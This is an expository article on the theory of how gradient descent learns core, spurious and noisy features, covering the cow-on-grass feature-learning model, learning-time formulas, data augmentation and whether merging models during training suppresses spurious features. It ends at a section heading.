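# How fast gradient descent learns true, spurious and noisy features, and whether merging models during training suppresses the bad ones

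## Background: features, training loss and averaged models

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the answer "cow" or "no cow". Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs agree with the known answers, or labels, on a set of training examples. Many settings of the weights can achieve this, and they may rely on different patterns in the data. Only some of these patterns also hold for new photographs. The training method partly determines which patterns a network learns and how early. One proposal for suppressing the patterns that do not hold for new photographs is to average the weights of several networks during training.

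### Cows, grass and pebbles

Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, discuss a network that learns to detect cows from photographs in which most cows stand on grass. The shape of the cow is a *core feature*, a pattern in the input that predicts the label in both the training data and new data. Grass is a *spurious feature*, which many training examples share and which predicts the label in the training data but not in general. A *noise pattern* is random detail in a single training example, such as the exact scatter of pebbles behind a cow in the desert, and is useful only for memorising that example. Shen and colleagues point out that a network can fit the whole training set without learning much about cows, by detecting grass and memorising the few desert cows.

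Real systems make mistakes of this kind. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave a commercial image tagger three photographs of cows. It returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on an alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another beach scene it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Networks also make the opposite error. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a green hillside with no animals on it, which a network might label as a herd of grazing sheep. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists other spurious features that earlier studies found, including image textures, infrequent tokens in text and clinical rules of thumb.

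### Training loss and gradient descent

Training needs a single number that measures how badly the network is doing, and that number is the training loss. Give a photograph the label $y=+1$ if it contains a cow and $y=-1$ if it does not, and let $F(w,x)$ be the network's output for photograph $x$ with weights $w$, where a positive output means "cow". The logistic loss over $n$ training examples is

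$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_iF(w,x_i)}\right).$$

The product $y_iF(w,x_i)$ is positive when the network classifies example $i$ correctly, and it grows with the network's confidence in the correct answer. An output of 0, which favors neither answer, gives a loss of about 0.69. A correct output of size 3 gives a loss of 0.05, and a wrong output of the same size gives 3.05. The loss depends only on this product, so any pattern that raises the product lowers the loss, whether the pattern comes from the cow or the grass.

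Gradient descent lowers $L$ step by step. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ is the list of slopes that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Each step moves the weights the opposite way:

$$w(t+1)=w(t)-\eta\,\nabla L(w(t)).$$

The small number $\eta$ is the step size. The loss is an average over $n$ examples, so its gradient is the average of their gradients. Grass that appears in 475 photographs therefore contributes to 475 terms of the average, while the pebbles contribute to only one. An example's term also shrinks as the network gets that example right, because it includes a factor that is one half when the output is 0 and about 0.05 when the output is correct with size 3.

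Computing all $n$ gradients for every step takes a lot of computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses the average gradient over a small random batch of examples, and goes through the training set batch by batch. One full pass is called an epoch. Practitioners often also alter each image at random, for example by cropping or flipping it, which is known as data augmentation. Two runs of SGD from the same starting weights will therefore follow different paths, because the order of the examples and the random alterations differ between runs.

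### Training error and test error

Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training. The two can diverge. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter language model repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (word pieces) of web text. More repetitions kept lowering the training loss, but the loss on held-out text eventually began to rise.

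Testing on held-out data from the same source will usually expose memorised noise, because the pebbles in one photograph do not appear in the next. It is much worse at exposing a spurious feature. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, half of them with cows, and grass appears in 95% of the cow photographs and 5% of the others. A network that detects only grass gets 950 right. It will also get about 95% right on new photographs from the same photographers, because cows and grass will still appear together about as often. The remaining 5%, cows off grass and grass without cows, form the *minority group*, the examples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. The network gets every example in this group wrong, so studies of spurious features report accuracy on it separately. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) rejects average accuracy as a measure for the same reason.

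Testing on data from a new source also exposes the problem. Beery and colleagues trained an animal classifier on images from ten camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, in the American Southwest. Its error was 19.06% on images taken at the same ten locations on other days and 41.04% at nine new locations, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to the animal cut the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, so much of the error came from the surroundings, but the error still more than doubled at the new locations. Lighting, camera type and the background left inside the crop could all contribute to the remaining gap, and the experiment does not separate them.

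Spurious features and noise patterns are easy to confuse, since both lower the training loss and both can fail on new data. Shen and colleagues even model a spurious feature as a noise vector that happens to appear in more than one example, and more often with one label than with the other. But the number of examples that share a pattern affects how soon gradient descent learns it, which test will reveal it, and whether averaging models can suppress it. Separately trained networks may memorise different noise patterns, which averaging could then dilute. Averaging may not dilute a spurious feature such as grass, because all of the networks have seen it.

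### Averaging gradients, outputs and weights

Gradient averaging happens within the training of a single model. If four computers compute gradients at the same weights, each on an equal quarter of a batch, averaging those gradients gives exactly the same training step as one computer processing the whole batch.

An ensemble averages outputs. It keeps $M$ trained models separate, runs all of them on each input and averages their answers, which may be raw scores or probabilities:

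$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}F(w_m,x).$$

Merging averages the weights, entry by entry, and then runs the one model that results:

$$F\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m,\;x\right).$$

The merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of its parents, whereas an ensemble takes $M$ times as much. The two formulas can give drastically different outputs because neural networks are not linear in their weights. If they were, the formulas would agree.

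A toy network with two internal units shows how. Unit 1 responds to horns and adds to the cow score with an outgoing weight of $+1$, while unit 2 responds to wheels and subtracts from the score with a weight of $-1$. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, so it computes the same function. An ensemble of the two behaves like either of them. Merging them, however, produces two identical units that each respond half to horns and half to wheels, and their outgoing weights average to zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every photograph. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) notes that a network with $L$ layers of $n$ units has $(n!)^L$ such reorderings, and nothing makes independently trained networks end up with the same one.

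Kim and colleagues observed this in language models. A single 300-million-parameter model averaged 58.47% on three question-answering benchmarks, and an ensemble of two, trained with different starting weights and data orders, reached 60.43%. Merging two models gave 35.37%, close to random guessing. But when both models continued training from the same already trained model, merging slightly outperformed the ensemble.

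### When merging works: a path of low loss

The usual explanation for that reversal looks at the straight line between two sets of weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, define the error barrier between two trained networks as

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}E\big((1-\alpha)w_1+\alpha w_2\big)-\tfrac12\big(E(w_1)+E(w_2)\big),$$

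where $E$ is the error, on training or test data; others use the loss in its place. The merged model is the midpoint, $\alpha=\tfrac12$. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are *linearly mode connected*, and merging them does little or no harm. With three or more models the average generally lies off all of the lines between pairs, so low barriers between pairs are encouraging without being a guarantee.

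To find out when this holds, Frankle and colleagues trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random data order and augmentation. When they split the copies at the start, the error midway between the finished networks rose to the level of random guessing in every case except a small network for handwritten digits. This rise nearly disappeared when a 20-layer network on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 was split after the first 3% of training, or a 50-layer network on the much larger ImageNet after the first 20%. Giving copies of the smaller networks a full-length training run after the split made no visible difference, so the result there does not seem to come from later copies having less time to drift apart. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reproduces the main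 finding.

So a common set of random starting weights is generally not enough; the models need to share a stretch of training as well. Fine-tuning, in which developers take a large trained model and train it a little further for a particular use, meets this condition automatically. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that companies often average several fine-tuned versions of one model to get their best performer. Part of the reason is that the shared training has already fixed which unit does what. Distance matters too. If $\beta$ bounds how quickly the gradient of the loss can change from place to place, then

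$$L\left(\frac{w_1+w_2}{2}\right)\le\frac{L(w_1)+L(w_2)}{2}+\frac{\beta}{8}\lVert w_1-w_2\rVert^2,$$

a standard bound that Song and Zheng use to explain why models that have stayed close together are safe to merge.

Curved paths of low loss often connect independently trained networks. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) recently found such paths between image generators. A curved path does not help with merging, because averaging two networks gives the midpoint of the straight line between them, which may be far from the curve. Reordering the units of one network to match the other can make the straight path low-loss too, but *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) still found large loss barriers after reordering when the networks were narrow.

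Song and Zheng cite a 2023 finding by Lubana and colleagues that models joined by a straight path of low loss tend to compute their answers in similar ways, and that simple paths do not join models that rely on fundamentally different features. Two networks that merge well may therefore both rely on the same spurious feature, such as grass in the background, and merging them may not remove it.

### The claim about merging during training

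In *DART* (Diversify-Aggregate-Repeat Training), Jain, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) train several *branches*, which are copies of one partly trained model, on differently altered versions of the data. They merge the branches part-way through training, restart each branch from the merged model, and repeat. They claim that this *intermediate aggregation* increases the *learning time* of noisy and spurious features, which is the number of training steps the network takes to learn them. Their proof concerns noise patterns, and they extend its conclusion to spurious features by describing these as a combination of core feature and noise.

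## How long it takes to learn a common feature, a rare feature and a noise pattern

The claim about merging concerns how long patterns take to learn, so testing it requires a setting simple enough to calculate those times. Jain and colleagues take their setting, including the data, the network and the learning times for ordinary training, from Shen and colleagues. In this setting, a pattern's size and the share of training examples that contain it determine how long it takes to learn.

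### The data and the network

Shen and colleagues represent an input as a set of $P$ patches, each a vector of $d$ numbers, like a photograph cut into small squares. One patch holds a core feature $y\,v_k$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $v_1,\dots,v_K$ are mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1. Each example contains one of the $K$ features, and $\rho_k$ is the fraction of examples that contain feature $k$. The features stand for different views of the same thing, so $v_1$ might be a cow facing right and $v_2$ a cow facing left. Photographs without a cow contain $-v_k$, a simplification that makes the two classes symmetric.

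A second patch holds the noise pattern $\xi_i$ of example $i$. The pattern's $d$ coordinates are independent Gaussian random numbers with variance $\sigma^2/d$, so the whole vector has a length close to $\sigma$, compared with 1 for a feature. The other patches are background and are blank for now. This setup adapts a "multi-view" model that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li introduced in 2020, partly to study ensembles.

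The network has $C$ weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_C$, called channels, and compares each of them with every patch:

$$F(w,x)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\psi(w_c\cdot x_p).$$

It counts as convolutional because it applies the same weights to all patches, wherever they sit in the image. It has two layers, but the second only adds up the results and has no trainable weights. The activation function $\psi$ is

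$$\psi(z)=\begin{cases}\operatorname{sign}(z)\,|z|^q/q & \text{if } |z|\le 1,\\[2pt] \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(|z|-\frac{q-1}{q}\right) & \text{if } |z|>1,\end{cases}$$

with $q$ at least 3. This function is very flat near zero and a straight line beyond 1. With $q=3$, an overlap of 0.01 between a channel and a patch adds only 0.0000003 to the output, while an overlap of 1 adds a third. That is why a pattern counts as learned when its overlap with some channel is about 1.

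Training starts from random Gaussian weights with a small standard deviation $\sigma_0$. A channel's overlap with a feature starts at around $\sigma_0$, and its overlap with a noise pattern at around $\sigma_0\sigma$, because the noise vector is $\sigma$ times as long. The network has room for channels along the features and channels along the noise patterns, and either kind can fit the training set perfectly. Which kind develops depends on which overlap grows faster.

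### The learning time of a feature

With small steps, gradient descent closely follows a continuous path on which the weights move at a speed given by the negative gradient. For the logistic loss this is

$$\frac{dw_c}{dt}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,y_i\sum_{p}\psi'(w_c\cdot x_{i,p})\,x_{i,p},\qquad s_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{y_iF(w,x_i)}},$$

where $x_{i,p}$ is patch $p$ of example $i$, and $t$ is the number of steps times the step size $\eta$. The factor $s_i$, which shrinks as the network gets example $i$ right, is about one half everywhere at the start.

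Now let $g=w_c\cdot v_k$ be the overlap of one channel with feature $k$. To find its speed, take the inner product of the equation above with $v_k$. The slope of the activation is $\psi'(z)=|z|^{q-1}$ for overlaps up to 1. An example that contains feature $k$ therefore contributes $y_i\cdot|g|^{q-1}\cdot y_i=|g|^{q-1}$, whatever its label. Examples with other features contribute nothing, because those features are at right angles to $v_k$. A fraction $\rho_k$ of the examples contribute, so for a channel whose overlap starts out positive

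$$\frac{dg}{dt}=\frac{\rho_k}{2}\,g^{q-1}+\text{a small remainder from the noise patches}.$$

An overlap that starts negative moves slowly towards zero and stalls there. The theorems below use a number of channels proportional to $\log d$, which makes it very likely that at least one channel starts with a positive overlap.

Dropping the remainder and the factor of one half leaves $g'=\rho_k\,g^{q-1}$. Under this equation $g^{2-q}$ falls at a constant rate:

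$$g(t)^{2-q}=g(0)^{2-q}-(q-2)\,\rho_k\,t.$$

The overlap starts at about $\sigma_0$ and reaches the order of 1 when the right-hand side has fallen to about 1. Up to constants, that takes

$$T_{\text{feature}}=\frac{1}{\sigma_0^{\,q-2}\,\rho_k}.$$

Growth of this kind is slow at first and then very fast. With $q=3$ and a starting overlap of 0.01, $1/g$ falls at a constant rate from 100 to 1, so the overlap takes about half of the learning time to grow from 0.01 to 0.02 and about nine tenths of it to reach 0.1. A feature can therefore look unlearned for most of the time it takes to learn it. With $q=2$, growth would be exponential, and the learning time would depend on $\sigma_0$ only through its logarithm.

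The remainder is small if the noise patches are nearly orthogonal to the feature. A random vector of length $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions has an inner product of about $\sigma/\sqrt d$ with any fixed direction. Even if all the noise patches' contributions had the same sign, they would stay below the main term as long as $\sigma^q/\sqrt d$ is far below $\rho_k$. At the start of training, their signs are random and they mostly cancel. Shen and colleagues still assume the worst case, where the signs all match, because the cancellation becomes hard to track once training makes the weights depend on the noise.

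### The learning time of a noise pattern

For the noise pattern of a single example $j$, let $h=y_j\,(w_c\cdot\xi_j)$. The calculation is the same, with two changes. Only one example out of $n$ contains $\xi_j$, so the fraction $\rho_k$ becomes $1/n$. And the inner product of the patch with itself is now about $\sigma^2$, where a feature has 1. This gives

$$h'=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,h^{q-1},\qquad h(0)\approx\sigma_0\sigma,\qquad T_{\text{noise}}=\frac{n}{\sigma_0^{\,q-2}\,\sigma^{q}}.$$

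Large noise speeds up the growth here by a factor of $\sigma^2$. It also makes the initial overlap larger, which shortens the learning time by another factor of $\sigma^{q-2}$.

The calculation again leaves out a remainder, mainly from the noise patches of the other $n-1$ examples. Each patch has an inner product of only about $\sigma^2/\sqrt d$ with $\xi_j$, but in the worst case their sum is smaller than the main term only if $\sqrt d$ is far above $n$, hence the condition that $d$ be far above $n^2$. Shen and colleagues suspect that $d$ far above $n$ would be enough.

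The two results are one formula. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, in *Understanding neural network training from the perspective of feature learning*, a set of later lecture slides, write the growth equation for a feature of any length, with its frequency and its squared length as separate factors. Solving that equation for a pattern of length $m$ in a fraction $f$ of the examples gives

$$T=\frac{1}{\sigma_0^{\,q-2}\,f\,m^{q}}.$$

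A core feature has frequency $f=\rho_k$ and size $m=1$, and a noise pattern has $f=1/n$ and $m=\sigma$. Since $q$ is at least 3, doubling a pattern's size cuts its learning time by a factor of at least eight, while doubling its frequency only halves the time.

### The cutoff

The feature comes before the noise if $T_{\text{feature}}$ is the shorter time. The two are equal when

$$\rho_k=\frac{\sigma^q}{n}.$$

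Below this frequency, the network memorises the noise in the examples that contain feature $k$ before it learns the feature. It then classifies those examples correctly, so their factors $s_i$ shrink and the gradient does little to grow the feature. Multiplying the frequency by $n$ shows that the number of training examples that contain the feature, $n\rho_k$, has to exceed $\sigma^q$. Collecting more photographs of right-facing cows does not help the network learn left-facing ones, because the number of left-facing examples stays the same.

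This example uses $q=3$, $\sigma_0=0.01$, $\sigma=2$, $n=1000$ and $d=10^8$, with ten features. One feature has a frequency of 0.991 and the other nine 0.001 each, so every rare feature appears in a single photograph. The cutoff is $8/1000=0.008$, or eight photographs. With a step size of 1 and constants dropped, the formulas give the times in the table. The last column previews the effect of data augmentation.

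| Pattern | Steps without augmentation | Steps with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Common feature | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| Rare feature | 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Noise in one example | 12,500 | 125,000 |

The network learns the common feature after about 100 steps and then gets 991 of the 1,000 photographs right. The gradient from those photographs fades long before the network can memorise their noise. After 12,500 steps, the network has memorised the noise in the other nine, but its overlap with a rare feature has grown only from 0.01 to about 0.011. It therefore does little better than guessing on new photographs with a rare feature.

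The data contain enough information to learn the features that the network misses. Shen and colleagues compare the network with a simple linear classifier that averages all the training patches, each multiplied by its label. Feature $k$ has weight $\rho_k$ in this average, and the noise changes the classifier's output on a new example by about $\sigma^2/\sqrt{nd}$. In the example, these values are 0.001 and 0.00001, so the linear classifier would learn all ten features. The neural network misses nine of them because its activation amplifies whatever already has a large overlap with its weights.

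The background patches are there to expose a weakness of linear classifiers. Suppose that many of them contain a faint feature pointing to the wrong class, $-\alpha\,y\,v_k$ with a small $\alpha$. A linear classifier adds these features up, and enough of them will outweigh the one correct patch. The network raises each small overlap to the power $q$, which makes their total negligible.

### Data augmentation changes the learning times

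Shen and colleagues report that augmentation raises a standard 18-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 96% with basic methods and 98% with advanced ones. For a small vision transformer, another type of image network, accuracy rises from 75% to 86% and 96%. They propose that augmentation works by changing how fast the network learns each feature. A common explanation is instead that it teaches the network to ignore changes that do not matter, such as small shifts. However, Azulay and Weiss found in 2019 that even networks trained with many shifted and rescaled images can react to a one-pixel shift when an image differs from those seen in training.

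In their model, augmentation consists of $K-1$ transformations that turn the features into one another, as a horizontal flip turns a right-facing cow into a left-facing one. The augmented training set contains the original examples and all their transformed copies, $nK$ in total, and every feature now has a frequency of $1/K$. The transformations also scramble the noise, so that each copy has a noise pattern nearly at right angles to the original. The learning times become

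$$T_{\text{feature}}=\frac{K}{\sigma_0^{\,q-2}},\qquad T_{\text{noise}}=\frac{nK}{\sigma_0^{\,q-2}\sigma^{q}}.$$

With ten features, these are the 1,000 and 125,000 steps in the table. The common feature takes ten times as long to learn as before, and the rare ones take a hundredth of the time. The network learns all ten well before it could memorise any noise, and it fits the whole training set after 1,000 steps instead of 12,500.

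Noise takes longer to learn because the transformations scramble it. If a transformation flipped the cow but left the pebbles unchanged, the same noise pattern would appear in $K$ of the $nK$ examples, and its learning time would still be 12,500 steps. The model would still learn the real features first, but by a much smaller margin.

The model's augmentation is also idealized. Someone must know which transformations turn rare features into common ones, and these transformations must cover all $K$ features evenly. Flipping a photograph works for the direction a cow faces, but no simple operation turns a photograph of a Hereford into one of a Highland cow.

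### Spurious features

Shen and colleagues treat a spurious feature as a fixed vector $u$ of length 1 that appears in a fraction $\rho_u^{(1)}$ of the examples with label $+1$ and a smaller fraction $\rho_u^{(-1)}$ of those with label $-1$. They give an outline of the argument and no formal proof. Unlike the core feature, $u$ does not change sign with the label, since grass looks the same with or without a cow. With $g=w_c\cdot u$, the equation at the start of training is therefore

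$$\frac{dg}{dt}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i\,:\,u\text{ in }x_i}y_i\,|g|^{q-1}+\text{a small remainder}.$$

Photographs of cows on grass increase the overlap, and photographs of grass without cows reduce it, so it grows at a speed that depends on the gap $\rho_u^{(1)}-\rho_u^{(-1)}$. The overlap with a background that is equally common in both classes would not grow, however often that background appears.

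The paper gives the resulting learning time as $n/\big(\sigma_0^{q-2}(\rho_u^{(1)}-\rho_u^{(-1)})\big)$. The factor $n$ appears to be a mistake. The sum runs over a number of examples proportional to $n$, which cancels the $1/n$ in front of it, but the last line of the paper's equation (7) keeps the $1/n$. In the very next paragraph the paper gives the size of the same term without it. Up to constants, the time should be

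$$T_{\text{spurious}}=\frac{1}{\sigma_0^{\,q-2}\left(\rho_u^{(1)}-\rho_u^{(-1)}\right)}.$$

With the extra $n$, a spurious feature of length 1 would always take longer to learn than noise with $\sigma$ above 1. That contradicts the paper's remark that a network can overfit a spurious feature even when the feature is smaller than the noise.

A related proof in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) supports the corrected version. The paper analyses a similar network with the activation $z^3$ and a spurious feature of strength $\beta_s$ that agrees with the label in a fraction $\hat\alpha$ of the training examples. The feature's overlap grows at a rate of at least $\beta_s^3(2\hat\alpha-1)$ times the square of the overlap, up to logarithmic factors. The network learns the feature after about $1/(\eta\,\beta_s^3\,\sigma_0)$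 steps, with no factor $n$. The factor $2\hat\alpha-1$ is the same kind of gap, since it is the share of examples where the feature agrees with the label minus the share where it disagrees. The factor $\beta_s^3$ matches the $m^q$ in the general formula for $q=3$.

The correction matters for merging because it changes whether a common spurious feature is learned before or after the noise. In the 1,000 photographs from the background section, grass appears behind 475 of the 500 cows and in 25 of the other 500 photographs. The net push towards learning grass comes from $475-25=450$ photographs, an effective frequency of 0.45. With $\sigma_0=0.01$ and $q=3$, the network learns grass after about 220 steps. The formula with the extra $n$ would give more than 100,000 steps, later than the noise. The network therefore learns a common spurious feature on a similar timescale to the common core feature,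 which took 100 steps, so any method that works by delaying slow patterns would have to treat it quite differently from noise.

Augmentation that balances the core features can even make the model learn grass before them. If it changes the cows but not the grass, grass still takes about 220 steps, but each of the ten core features now takes 1,000. To slow the learning of grass, the augmentation has to change the grass itself. Shen and colleagues suggest blurring the image, which weakens fine textures more than large shapes. By the general formula with $q=3$, halving the strength of the grass feature would multiply its learning time by eight.

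### What the theorems prove

The derivation so far is heuristic because it follows each overlap separately and drops the remainders. Shen and colleagues prove two theorems that control the remainders for core features and noise. Both theorems rely on the following assumptions, where "far below" means that the ratio of the two quantities goes to zero as the dimension $d$ grows.

- The feature $v_1$ appears in a constant fraction of the examples, and every other feature appears in far fewer than $\sigma^q$ examples.
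- The noise is large, but $\sigma^q$ is far below $n$.
- The initial weights are small, with $\sigma_0$ far below $1/\sigma$.
- The product $nK$ is far below $\sigma_0^{q-1}\sigma^{q-1}\sqrt d$, which forces $d$ to be far above $n^2$.
- The faint wrong-way features in the background have a strength within a certain range.

Training uses full-batch gradient descent, not SGD, with a small step size and a number of channels proportional to $\log d$.

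Theorem 3 covers training without augmentation. It considers the first step $\bar T$ at which the network classifies every training example correctly with a fixed margin. With high probability, $\bar T$ is about $n/(\eta\,\sigma_0^{q-2}\sigma^q)$, the learning time of noise. At no point up to then has the network learned any of the features $v_2,\dots,v_K$, and its test error is at least

$$\left(\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt C}\right)\right)\sum_{k=2}^{K}\rho_k.$$

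This is roughly the error of a network that guesses on every example with a rare feature. With the frequencies of the worked example, the average error is small, about 0.45%, but all the errors are on the rare cows. When trained on the augmented set, the network fits all the examples after about $K/(\eta\,\sigma_0^{q-2})$ steps, and its test error is then close to zero (Theorem 4).

Both theorems cover training only until the network first fits the training data perfectly. They do not establish whether it would learn the rare features if training continued, although the gradients should be small by then. They also do not cover SGD, which nearly all real training uses.

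The condition on $nK$ is even more restrictive than it looks. The paper's example values, which satisfy all the assumptions, are $q=3$, $\sigma_0=d^{-0.15}$, $\sigma=d^{0.1}$, $n=d^{0.33}$ and $K=d^{0.06}$. With these values, $nK$ is $d^{0.39}$ and has to be far below $d^{0.40}$. The limit is larger than $nK$ by a factor of $d^{0.01}$, which reaches 10 only when $d$ is $10^{100}$. The theorems therefore describe mathematical behavior in the limit of very large $d$, rather than any network that could be built.

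The worked example does not meet the condition either, as $nK$ is 10,000 there and would have to be far below 4. Before augmentation, it does meet the heuristic's looser requirement, since $\sqrt d$ is ten times $n$. After augmentation, $\sqrt d$ only equals the number of examples, so the worst-case bound no longer guarantees anything and the calculation relies on the expected but unproven cancellation. The conditions are sufficient for the proof and probably much stronger than necessary, but evidence for the learning times at realistic sizes has to come from experiments.

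### Cats and dogs with a planted row of pixels

Shen and colleagues tested the idea on the cat and dog photographs in CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels. They generated one row of 32 random numbers and added it to the first colour channel of a share $p$ of the training images. They added it at a fixed row in the upper half of cat images and at a fixed row in the lower half of dog images, so its position predicted the label during training. The test images had no added row.

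They trained a 20-layer network in three ways. The baseline used the central 28 by 28 pixels of every image. The second used a random 28 by 28 crop in each epoch, which also moved the planted row up or down. The third moved only the planted row, by up to two pixels in either direction, and then took the central crop, so the cats and dogs stayed the same as in the baseline.

When the planted rows were next to each other in the middle of the image, at rows 15 and 16, both augmentations kept test accuracy nearly constant for almost all values of $p$. This is expected, because after the shifts the row positions for cats and dogs largely overlapped and no longer predicted the label well. When the rows were further apart, at 12 and 19 or at 9 and 22, the shifted row still always lay in the upper half for cats and in the lower half for dogs, so it predicted the label as well as before. Even so,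 shifting it improved test accuracy. Random cropping could improve accuracy further, which fits the idea that it also spreads out the useful features.

This is good evidence that augmentation can weaken a spurious feature without removing the information in it. The shifts may do this by splitting one frequent pattern into five, each a fifth as frequent and so slower to learn. But the experiment measured only final accuracy, so it can't confirm that the network learned the row more slowly. The experiment also lies outside the mathematical model, whose network applies the same weights to every patch and ignores the patch's position, which the real network evidently can use. Because the same row appears equally often in cats and dogs, the gap between the classes would be zero in the model, and its network could not use the row at all.

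In one of two further experiments that bear on the theory, Shen and colleagues built training sets of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images from a smaller number of independent images plus augmented copies, which stayed fixed throughout training. When at least half of the images were independent, so that each had at most one altered copy, an augmented copy raised test accuracy nearly as much as a new image did. This counts against the usual explanation that augmentation teaches a network to ignore shifts in general, since a single altered copy can hardly do that.

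The other experiment used artificial inputs of 15 pixels, in which the useful feature could appear at any pixel. The researchers started with a balanced training set and added examples with the feature at pixel 3. Unless the noise was very large, training on the larger set gave the same or lower accuracy on a balanced test. The cutoff predicts unchanged accuracy, because extra examples of one feature leave $n\rho_k$ unchanged for the others, but it does not explain why accuracy sometimes fell.

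### The same threshold in later work

Later papers on this kind of model usually use a signal-to-noise ratio to compare how fast the feature and the noise are learned. This ratio is the length of the feature divided by the length of the noise. In the notation used here, features have length 1, so $\mathrm{SNR}=1/\sigma$. Most of these papers have a single core feature that appears in every example, so $\rho=1$ and the cutoff $\rho=\sigma^q/n$ becomes $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q=1$.

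*Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (Ding, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives this same threshold for ordinary training with an activation of power $q$ above 2. The network learns the feature when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ is above a constant, up to logarithmic factors, and memorises noise when it is below. The paper mainly studies private training, which adds random noise to every gradient step to hide the influence of any one person's data. This privacy noise imposes a second condition, which requires a stronger feature. In simulations with $q=3$, ordinary training favoured the feature at an SNR of 0.6 and memorised noise at 0.2. With the strictest privacy setting, an SNR of 0.6 was no longer enough to favour the feature, but 3 was. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) has the same cutoff in rearranged form, with noise dominating ordinary gradient descent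 when $1/\mathrm{SNR}$ is at least about $n^{1/q}$. For 1,000 examples and $q=3$, noise dominates when it is at least about ten times as long as the feature.

The threshold depends on the activation function. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025), noise dominates standard gradient descent when the SNR is below about $1/\sqrt n$, as the formula gives for $q=2$. With 1,000 examples, the noise would have to be about 32 times as long as the feature, compared with ten times for $q=3$. A flatter activation (larger $q$) makes memorisation easier because it increases the effect of large noise's head start.

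*On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a quadratic activation and proves that the switch is sharp. If $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is above one constant, the classifier learns the feature and hardly any noise, and if it is below another constant, the reverse happens. The paper contrasts this with diffusion models, which generate images and are trained to remove noise from corrupted ones. In a similar network trained that way, the overlaps with the feature and with the noise at first grow at a steady pace, and training can reach a point where their ratio is about $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. Near the threshold, the network then learns both to a similar degree. Whether a network learns one and almost none of the other therefore depends on the training objective as well as the data.

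A plain ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones, has no flat region around zero to amplify a head start. *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) studies ReLU networks that inherit some of their weights from another network. The paper's threshold for good test accuracy depends on the dimension $d$ as well as on the sample sizes, the feature and the noise. The cutoff for the linear classifier above also contains $d$, but $\sigma^q/n$ does not. The result still requires $d$ to be at least of order $n^2$, up to logarithmic factors, so replacing the special activation with a standard one does not remove the requirement for very high dimension.

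## Why noise in single examples is fitted late

The learning times above come from a small network with an unusual activation, in dimensions far higher than any real network has, but part of the explanation applies much more generally. Each step of gradient descent updates the weights using the mean of the examples' gradients. Averaging preserves the components that the examples share and shrinks those that appear in only one example.

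### One shared direction and 100 private ones

Suppose that there are 100 training examples and that the direction which lowers the loss of example $i$ fastest is $c+u_i$. The vector $c$ is the same for all examples, and $u_i$ helps only example $i$. All 101 vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The mean direction is

$$c+\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}u_i.$$

A small step of size $\eta$ along this mean lowers the loss of each training example by about $1.01\,\eta$, of which $1.00\,\eta$ comes from the shared direction and $0.01\,\eta$ from the private one. The same step lowers the loss of a new example with its own private direction by $1.00\,\eta$. Without the shared direction, the step would lower the loss of each training example by only $0.01\,\eta$ and would not lower the loss of a new example.

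Wrong labels make the private directions matter. Take a linear model with one weight $s$ for a shared pattern and one weight for each example's private pattern, all starting at zero. The correct output is $+1$ for every example, but ten of the 100 have the wrong label, $-1$. Let $p$ be the private weight of a correctly labelled example and $-q$ that of a wrongly labelled one. Gradient descent on half the mean squared error then follows

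$$\frac{ds}{dt}=0.9\,(1-s-p)-0.1\,(1+s-q),\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{1-s-p}{100},\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{1+s-q}{100}.$$

With a step size of 0.1, $s$ comes within 5% of 0.8 after about 30 steps and then stays close to it. The output for a wrongly labelled example is $s-q$, which turns negative only once $q$ passes 0.8, after about 600 steps. Between those two points, the model gives all 100 examples their true label. It eventually fits the ten wrong labels too, but a new example still gets an output of 0.8, because the model hasn't been trained on that example's private pattern.

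The weight $q$ grows from the first step, so the model starts fitting the wrong labels immediately but fits them slowly. *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021) reports that real networks also learn easy and difficult examples at the same time, but learn the difficult ones more slowly. Randomly labelled examples behave like extremely difficult ones.

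### Coherent gradients

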